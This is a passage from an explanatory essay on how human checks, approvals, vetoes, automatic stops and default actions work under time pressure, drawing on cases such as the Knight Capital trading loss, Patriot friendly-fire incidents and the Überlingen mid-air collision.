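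The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, looked at them for three or four seconds and decided that they were Hinds, a Russian-made type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman looked from farther away for two or three seconds, could not identify the helicopters and answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took the answer as confirmation, and each pilot fired a missile.

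The wingman may well have failed to speak up because he already knew the lead pilot's answer. His check was primed, like most of the nurses' double-checks in the children's hospital. If he had been required to name the type before hearing the lead pilot's opinion, he would have had to admit that he couldn't tell. Deference to a superior does not explain his silence, because he was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron and the lead pilot was a captain.

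Investigators disagreed about whether the lead pilot had waited for his wingman's answer. The accident board concluded that the wingman's reply, "Tally two", had reasonably led the lead pilot to believe that the wingman had identified the helicopters himself. The officer who examined the criminal charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied. If so, he reasoned, the lead pilot had relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. He recommended dismissing the charges, and the U.S. Air Force dropped them.

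An officer aboard the AWACS also had the authority to stop the attack. About a week earlier, another officer in the same role had to tell F-15 pilots repeatedly to break off an interception before they obeyed. The director of air operations then told the fighter pilots' representative that this officer's word was final. On 14 April the officer on duty knew about the interception but did not intervene, because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack. The pilots were supposed to report unidentified aircraft to him directly but did not. GAO found it difficult to say whether a direct report would have changed the outcome.

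The pilots also had time to check. The helicopters were not behaving in a hostile way. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone. The wingman said in hindsight that the pilots should have made another pass.

### Three people approve the same wrong payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics firm Revlon. It sent nearly $900 million instead, repaying the whole loan with its own money.

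The payment was part of a transaction in which some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one. According to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an account of the case by the law firm Cadwalader, the easiest way to process this in the bank's software was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the loan. The lenders would then receive their interest, while the principal would go to an internal account. But the software sent every payment out of the bank unless somebody overrode that default.

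Citibank had a "six-eye" procedure, in which one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that all three believed they could keep the principal inside the bank by changing a single field. The software's instructions required them to change two others as well. The third person saw the internal account in the field they had changed and replied that the principal was going there. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning was not surprising.

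All three people looked at the entry and found what they expected. A fourth person with the same belief would probably have approved it too. A better check would have been to compare the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million it meant to send. If the warning had shown that total, any of them could have spotted the mistake without understanding the software.

The lenders might also have caught the mistake, since they knew that nobody had told them to expect a repayment. Some returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. He found that they had believed the payment was deliberate, partly because such a large mistake by such a large bank seemed so unlikely. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), an appeals court reversed the decision because the loan was not yet due and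 the payment was surprising enough for the lenders to suspect a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022. The lenders had independent information that the bank's approvers lacked, but they also had a strong financial reason not to ask questions.

### A false display at Bybit

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The U.S. Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several authorised people to sign any transfer from the wallet, and the required number signed. The attackers had falsified the display, so the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. The transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet.

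Requiring several signatures protects against one stolen key or one dishonest employee, but not against a false display that every signer trusts. To catch the deception, at least one signer needed to see the transaction in a form a person could understand, on a device that did not rely on the same service. Many signing devices at the time showed complicated transactions only as strings of code, which few people could read.

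The two cases call for different remedies. Better training might have prevented the Citibank payment, because the instructions were correct and the staff had misunderstood them. Bybit's signers would have seen false information on their screens even if they had known their software perfectly.

### When the junior person has doubts

In other cases the second person does suspect a mistake but does not say so firmly enough. Juniors understandably hesitate, because they are often wrong when they disagree with a senior colleague, who usually knows more and may also decide who gets promoted. But if a needless challenge causes a minute's irritation and a missed danger kills someone, the junior should speak up even when probably wrong. However, the junior has to bear the irritation, while the benefit goes mostly to the patient or the passengers.

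In an experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do so when a researcher stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult their colleagues. This time 16 of the 18 nurses did not comply. Knowing the drug and having someone to ask may have made it much easier to resist the order, although attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the 11 years between the studies.

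Around 2000, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline pilots how they would respond to a colleague's mistake. Captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint. Yet both groups thought statements such as "We need to turn now" worked better than hints.

A graded challenge gives the junior person a prepared series of steps, so they do not have to invent a polite objection in an emergency. In one version, the junior person asks a question, then states a concern, then says that the action is unsafe, and finally stops it or takes over. Under the related two-challenge rule, a pilot takes control if the other pilot does not respond properly to two challenges.

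Tests of this training have had mixed results. In a 2009 study by May Pian-Smith and colleagues, 40 trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more often in a simulation after learning the two-challenge rule. But the study compared the same trainees before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A randomised trial of 71 experienced anaesthetists, published by Daniel Raemer and colleagues in 2016, found that a workshop on speaking up made no significant difference. A 2006 review by Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that pilots generally liked teamwork training, which usually covers challenging a captain, and often learned from it. The review could not establish whether this training prevented accidents.

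A graded challenge would not have helped the F-15 wingman, who felt comfortable with the decision. A fixed vocabulary might have helped if the rules had allowed only "identified" or "not identified" and treated any other answer as "not identified".

### Remedies for shared error

If both people might rely on the same false record or display, the best remedy is to give them separate information. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the daily schedule, gave them radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. The reasoning behind these changes is sound, but nobody has run an experiment to show how much they helped. Separate information can cause false stops when the sources disagree for innocent reasons. If that happened with 1 per cent of payments, a bank making 10,000 payments a day would have 100 extra queries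 a day. The sources may also be less separate than they look. For example, phoning a customer to confirm a payment is no use if the phone number came from a forged invoice.

Hiding the first answer helps when the second person might copy it. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to a lawyer in Oregon, and colleagues who knew his conclusion confirmed it. Itiel Dror and colleagues later showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to match about five years earlier, but said that the pair came from the FBI's mistake. Only one expert still said that the prints matched. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result agrees with Cymek's finding that second inspectors did not check less when they could not see a partner's ratings. The drawbacks are that doing the work twice takes time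 and that the two people cannot discuss it, at least until both have recorded an answer. Hiding the first answer would not have prevented Citibank's mistake, because each person would have made it alone.

Different training is meant to prevent that kind of error, but it may not work as well as hoped. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some problems are hard for everyone, whatever their training. A confusing payment screen could similarly lead two approvers to make the same mistake, although their work differs from programming. Training people differently also requires two courses and may make it harder for colleagues to understand each other.

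If the problem is shirking, individual feedback is the remedy with the best experimental support, since people who expected it checked about as carefully as those working alone. Shepperd (1993) argues in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* that people put in less effort when they see no value in contributing, when they think their contribution won't affect the result, or when contributing demands too much of them. The matching remedies are to reward contributions, make each one indispensable and reduce the effort it takes. Making each checker solely responsible for certain fields on a form would make their contribution indispensable, but then nobody would double-check those fields. Giving feedback requires knowing which errors a person missed, so someone has to plant errors or review a sample of the work. If managers judge checkers only on the errors they miss, the checkers may start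 objecting to everything.

Rotating pairs makes it harder for two people to build the trust they need to steal together. In a laboratory experiment that Klaus Abbink published in 2004, pairing officials with different potential bribers each round led to substantially less bribery than keeping the same pairs. But people who know each other may work better as a team. In a 1986 NASA simulator study, crews who had just flown together for several days were more tired than crews who had not flown together, but made fewer serious errors. Frequent rotation therefore makes more sense for people who guard cash or keys than for cockpit crews, who must notice each other's mistakes.

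## What should happen when there is too little time to judge?

Separate information, hidden answers and graded challenges all take time. Some systems can do serious harm before a second person has finished reading the screen. Their designers have to decide which judgements people can make during an emergency, which they must make beforehand, and what the machine does if nobody answers.

### The time budget

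A human check can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond < time to harm.

Suppose a tank will overflow ten minutes after a valve sticks open. An alarm sounds after two minutes, and the operator needs three minutes to work out which valve is at fault, one to decide, and two to walk to it. The valve then takes a minute to close. The total is nine minutes, so the tank doesn't overflow. If the plant also requires a supervisor's approval, which takes two minutes to get, the total is eleven minutes and the tank overflows, even though both people made the right decision. Moving the valve's control to the operator's desk would save the two-minute walk and leave enough time for the supervisor's approval.

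In other cases the damage builds up for as long as the system runs, so every step in an approval procedure allows more damage.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over about 45 minutes, and the firm ultimately lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it happened.

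The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had installed new code on the router in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still had an old function that no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

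Knight lost time at almost every step. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool lagged under the volume of trades and did not display the account's limit.

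Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

The loss averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only a rough estimate of what delay cost, because the loss came from positions that Knight still held when the orders stopped, and the amount depended on later share prices. The table uses the average to compare ways of stopping the router. All the times in the table except the last are assumptions.

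| Who or what stops the router | Time taken | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit | 1 second | $0.2 million |
| One trader who may disconnect it alone | 2 minutes | $20 million |
| Two managers who must both agree | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| Technicians who look for the fault first | 45 minutes | $460 million |

On these figures, waiting for two managers to agree costs about $31 million more than letting one trader act. A needless disconnection also costs money because customers' orders go unfilled. But if that cost were $100,000 a minute, disconnecting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault was above 1 per cent.

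A few days earlier, when the mistake was still harmless, an hour-long check by a second person would have cost only an hour's wages. Knight did not require another technician to review the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server.

### How long people need

Much of the research on how quickly people can take over from a machine comes from automated driving. In a typical experiment, a driver in a simulator reads or watches a video until the car signals them to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20.

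Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, so a distraction that slows the typical driver may slow some drivers a great deal.

If designers allow only the average takeover time, many drivers will take over too late. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. An allowance of 3 seconds would be too short for 41 per cent of takeovers, 5 seconds for 9 per cent and 10 seconds for about 0.3 per cent. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that their own meta-analysis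 used average times, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers.

The time drivers take to resume control varies even more when nothing is urgent. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers who could choose when to take over did so in about 2 to 26 seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reports Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers with more time available generally took longer to resume control but performed better afterwards, presumably because they used the extra seconds to look around. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane, so takeover times measured in emergencies understate how long people need to understand a situation. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more alert than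 a commuter on an empty motorway.

The nuclear industry gives operators far more time. In accident analyses, designers often assume an initial period when operators do nothing useful and the plant must stay safe without them. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems to handle faults that need a response within about 30 minutes, and German standards also use 30 minutes. American regulators may accept a faster manual action if the company running the plant shows that operators can complete it with time to spare. The evidence usually includes simulator trials.

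Operators may still act during this period, but the design can't depend on it. Thirty minutes is a cautious round number, not a measurement of how long people need to think. It also reflects the danger of acting on a first impression. About two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, an automatic system began pumping water into the reactor. Within another three minutes, operators who thought there was too much water had cut the flow, which helped to uncover the core. Like Knight's technicians, they made things worse by acting before they understood the fault.

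### Approving and vetoing in a hurry

Aviation researchers use the term "management by consent" for automation that needs the pilot's approval. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well this works by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control.

Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals. In others, the instruction was sound, but the aircraft's automated systems were going to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and approved actions they should have stopped. They did worst with the second kind of conflict, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

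One explanation, from Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), is that pilots tend to check the instruments that will confirm what they expect the automation to do, so they may not look where an unexpected change would appear. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for a descent when a pilot selects a different runway. A pilot who checks only that the new runway appears on the screen will not notice the deletion. Even among pilots who opened the page with the necessary information, nearly a quarter in one simulator study missed the error because the page was so cluttered.

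Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control tended to be poor at detecting conflicts, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. The pilots who distrusted the automation may also have understood it less well.

People often answer approval requests even when they have too little time to judge them. This weakens the supposed safety advantage of requiring approval, which is that nothing happens without an answer. In the earlier example, where a bad action loses 100, the average value per action is −3.2 when a reviewer approves 80 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones. If haste makes the reviewer approve 50 per cent of the bad ones, the value falls to −15.2, and it would be better to let every request expire.

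Aviation researchers call a veto "management by exception". Olson and Sarter did not compare it with approval, but Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it in an experiment on a proposed system of air traffic control. Aircraft would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked through a series of possible incidents. If controllers stepped in early, they found it hard to justify disrupting a flight that might have been fine, but if they waited until the danger was clear, they had to take over a difficult situation with little time left. An alarm to signal when to step in would not remove the dilemma, because somebody would still have to choose how early it sounded.

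No experiment described here shows whether approval or a veto leads to better judgement under time pressure. What happens if the person responds too late is a stronger reason to choose one over the other.

### One minute in a Patriot battery

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as a U.S. Army psychologist. The Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it when in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern.

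During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft, shot down on 22 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

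The crew had a minute, which is longer than most drivers need to take over a car, but they had little information to judge with. The Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler method of identification. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a real missile.

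The U.S. Army responded by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. In the next incident, interference created a false missile track on the radar. The officer in charge ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent target, the missile found a U.S. Navy F-18. The second look failed because the order that prepared the launcher also authorised it to fire.

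Requiring approval might not have prevented these deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Department of Defense, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic, but the Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrongly identified target. If so, the crews in those incidents could have withheld approval but accepted the system's identification.

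Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Two of its 11 engagements (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that the automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and called for more operator control.

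More human control also has risks. The U.S. Navy's Aegis air defence system can do much the same as the Patriot, but the navy trains its crews to make more of the decisions. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending.

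After the F-18 incident, the U.S. Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get that permission. The new rule therefore changed the default from firing to holding fire when there was too little time to ask. Iraq launched no more missiles that the Patriots needed to intercept, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have caused.

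### Set the criteria in advance

People can decide beforehand what to do in an emergency that leaves no time to weigh the evidence. Before each take-off, airline pilots work out a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they stop on the runway. If it fails above V1, they take off with the remaining engine, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The certification rules for large aircraft add the distance covered in two seconds at V1 to the stopping distance, to allow for a delay. At 140 knots, this adds about 144 metres.

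V1, the takeoff decision speed, works well as a rule because a pilot makes the complicated judgement about weight, weather and runway length at the gate, where a colleague has time to check it. During takeoff, the pilot can then compare the aircraft's speed with V1 instead of weighing those factors again.

Pilots follow another set of criteria much less consistently. Most airlines require an approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or often 500 feet in clear weather. Typical limits are 20 knots above the target speed and a descent of 1,000 feet a minute. If the aircraft is outside the limits, the pilots should abandon the landing and go around. According to research by the Flight Safety Foundation, they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

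Most of these flights land safely, which may be why pilots ignore the rule. They may also believe they can still correct the approach, and sometimes they are right. An organisation that wants people to follow such a rule has to make its limits credible and find out what happens when someone breaks them, or build the limits into the machine.

### Narrow what the machine may do

A machine that can do only limited harm gives people more time to respond. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, including both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate, those positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. If the limit had cut off the router and Knight had lost the same proportion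 of its position, the loss would have been about $140,000.

A $2 million limit might often have stopped legitimate trading, because the account also held positions from normal business. A higher limit would still have helped. At $100 million, the router would have stopped after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

An American rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders above a financial limit, which each firm chose in advance. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges in the first enforcement action under that rule. Another part of Knight already had an automatic shutdown that took effect when trading losses passed a limit.

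Speed limits work the same way. The first international regulation for cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, UN Regulation No. 157, took effect in 2021 and limited such systems to 60 kilometres an hour on motorway-type roads. If the system needs the driver, it normally gives them at least ten seconds to respond. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in that time. Regulators later raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. To give the driver the same time to respond at the higher speed, the car's sensors have to detect hazards much farther ahead.

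### Add delay

A system can also wait before it does anything irreversible. American stock exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
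| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The exchanges have a separate rule for individual shares. For most large companies, a share may normally trade no more than 5 per cent above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait lets the market recover from a single mistaken order without a pause.

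Even a short delay may help when the traders are machines. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds in a major contract based on the S&P 500, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The pause was too short for people to confer, but it gave other buyers and their software time to return. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single case cannot establish that it caused the recovery.

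A badly chosen threshold for halting trading can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both thresholds were reached that day. On 7 January the market reached the second threshold within minutes of resuming from the 15-minute halt, and it closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell quickly. The authorities suspended the scheme that evening.

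Delay also protects people whom someone else is rushing. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or the police. A fraudster often depends on the victim acting before talking to anyone. A hold can also disrupt legitimate payments, such as one needed to complete a house purchase that afternoon, so the bank needs a specific reason for it.

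Delay is useful if new information can arrive during it, as it probably would have in the Tornado's case, and if waiting does not cause the harm. Two approvers who look at the same forged invoice for four days will probably reach the same decision they would have reached on the first day.

### Stop first and decide later

When stopping is safe but nobody could react in time, a machine can stop automatically and leave people to decide when it restarts. A residual-current device, which protects people from electric shock, compares the current leaving a household circuit with the current returning. If some of it is missing, it may be flowing through a person. A device with the common 30-milliamp rating must cut the power within 0.3 seconds when the leak reaches that level. The power stays off until somebody resets the switch, which gives people time to check whether an appliance is faulty.

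European rules for automated trading combine several kinds of stop. A firm must have what traders call a kill switch, which immediately cancels all its unexecuted orders. Its monitoring system must issue alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average rate of loss, even that delay would cost about $850,000, so the rules also require an automatic stop. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has run and have it disabled after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

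The European rules let each firm choose that number. Such a limit might have caught Knight's router, which kept sending the same kind of order for the same customers. But a kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

Automatic stops make it easier for people to use their judgement, because they can investigate without losing $10 million a minute. But if a trading strategy stops 20 times a day for harmless reasons, whoever restarts it will soon learn to do it without checking why it stopped.

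### When nobody answers

The default outcome matters most when time is short, because more answers arrive late. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example answers in time for only half of the proposed actions, and still gets 20 per cent of those answers wrong.

| Loss from a bad action | Value if silence means no | Value if silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.6 | −18.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

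A reviewer's silence should count as approval only if acting without any review would be better than doing nothing, which in this example means that the loss from a bad action is less than 15. The reviewer's skill does not affect this choice, because the default applies only to cases they never reach. The reason for the silence does matter. If attackers can jam a radio link or flood the reviewer with requests, they can choose when the default takes effect, and the unanswered actions may be much worse than average.

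The calculation treats doing nothing as harmless. Halting is the right default when the system is safe once stopped and can stay safe until somebody answers. Bank transfers meet this condition, as do many of the requests that AI agents submit for approval.

Continuing is better when an interruption would do more harm than the fault. Hospitals often supply operating theatres through an electrical system that sounds an alarm but keeps working after a first insulation fault, because cutting the power could stop equipment that is keeping a patient alive. The same fault in a kitchen would cut off the power. For a similar reason, an aircraft that has passed V1, the takeoff decision speed, should continue, even though stopping was the right default a second or two earlier.

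Slowing down gradually suits systems that are dangerous both at full speed and when they stop abruptly. If a driver does not respond to an automated lane-keeping system within ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes gently, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, it stops from 60 km/h in about 35 metres and 4 seconds, and from 130 km/h in about 163 metres and 9 seconds. The driver can still take over while it slows. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is not safe, so stopping on the hard shoulder is a better default for cars that can reach it.

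Slowing down could also have given Knight's managers time to decide. If the router had cut its trading rate to a tenth when its position looked abnormal, Knight would have lost about $1 million a minute. Two managers who took five minutes to decide would then have lost the firm $5 million instead of $51 million. Customers would have waited longer for their orders, but slowing down on a false alarm would have cost much less than shutting down completely.

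The best default can change from one job to the next. Operators can't command a drone after it loses its radio link, so with many drones they can choose before take-off whether the aircraft will then hover, land or fly home. Landing is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a crowd, and flying home may take the drone into a crane that was not on its outward route.

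## When should a machine overrule a person, and when should it yield?

A default determines what happens when nobody responds. Engineers of airliners, fighter jets and rockets have also had to decide in advance whether the person or the machine prevails when their commands conflict, and they have reached different answers.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane from Bergamo to Brussels collided above the German town of Überlingen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, reports that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died.

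Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic collision alarm. It queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their distance and altitude to estimate how soon they might collide. It first gives a traffic alert so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, usually a spoken instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange signals so that one instructs its pilots to climb and the other to descend.

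Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend at almost the same time as their alarm told them to climb. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), which reflects an early stage of the inquiry, puts the alarm first. The timeline in the German investigators' final report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), puts the controller first by seven seconds, so the crew had already started to obey him when the alarm told them to climb. One crew member pointed out the alarm's instruction, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, whose screen did not show the alarms' instructions, repeated his instruction to descend 14 seconds after first giving it.

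The Boeing's pilots followed their alarm and descended. The other crew also descended, although their alarm had called for a climb, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the alarms. If both crews had followed their alarms after five seconds, the delay that TCAS allows for a pilot to react, they would have had 31 seconds to move apart. At 1,500 feet a minute each, or 50 feet a second combined, they would have gained about 1,550 feet of vertical separation, ignoring the time an aircraft takes to change its path.

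The controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. Seventy-one people died because one crew followed the controller while the other followed the alarm. A fixed rule about which takes priority prevents that combination, whichever comes first. Putting the alarm first still makes sense because it issues an advisory only when aircraft are already too close, which often means that a controller has made a mistake, and it measures the distance without relying on him.

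### The alarm takes precedence

Before the accident, pilots had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a history on an aviation company's blog, says the TCAS pilots' guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found the international rules ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently.

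The same thing had nearly happened in January 2001, when a controller in Japan mistakenly told one of two Japan Airlines aircraft to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of the alarm while the other crew obeyed their alarm, and the aircraft narrowly missed each other. Japan asked for the alarm to take precedence in its report on the incident, which came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization made that the rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug.

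Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association. They must tell the controller as soon as an advisory makes them deviate from an instruction, and return to their assigned altitude once the alarm announces that the conflict is over. The controller stops giving that aircraft instructions until the crew reports that they are clear of the conflict. American pilots may ignore an advisory if they think following it would endanger the flight or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

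Pilots often fail to follow the rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), by the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that crews correctly followed only 38 per cent of advisories. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, notes that in 34 per cent of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction, and that earlier studies found much the same. The results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and twice as many were overreacting.

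If the crews of two aircraft each followed their collision-avoidance advisories 38 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would do so in about 14 per cent of encounters. Most encounters still end safely, because the alarm has to go off whenever aircraft might collide, and most of those aircraft would have missed each other without it.

The study does not explain why pilots failed to comply, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the safety website SKYbrary, says that this needs separate research. Some crews may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Radar shows only what an aircraft did, so it can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a slow or mistaken response. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the advisory, which removes the slow response, though pilots can still disconnect it.

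### A jet that pulls itself up

In fighter jets, the machine may have to act because the pilot can't. A hard turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's head to make the pilot pass out, and a pilot who has lost track of which way is up may fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory, attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

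The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. It also calculates whether the aircraft could still escape by rolling upright and pulling up. When that escape path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the U.S. Air Force's fighter units, explains that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose, so a system that kept interrupting them would be dangerous in combat, and they would probably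 switch it off.

Waiting until the last moment makes false stops much rarer. By then a pilot in control would almost always have pulled up, so a continuing dive is strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented in one low pass in 1,000. If the system acted early and interrupted 10 per cent of deliberate passes, it would make about 100 needless interruptions for every rescue. If it acted so late that it interrupted only one deliberate pass in 10,000, it would make about one needless interruption for every ten rescues.

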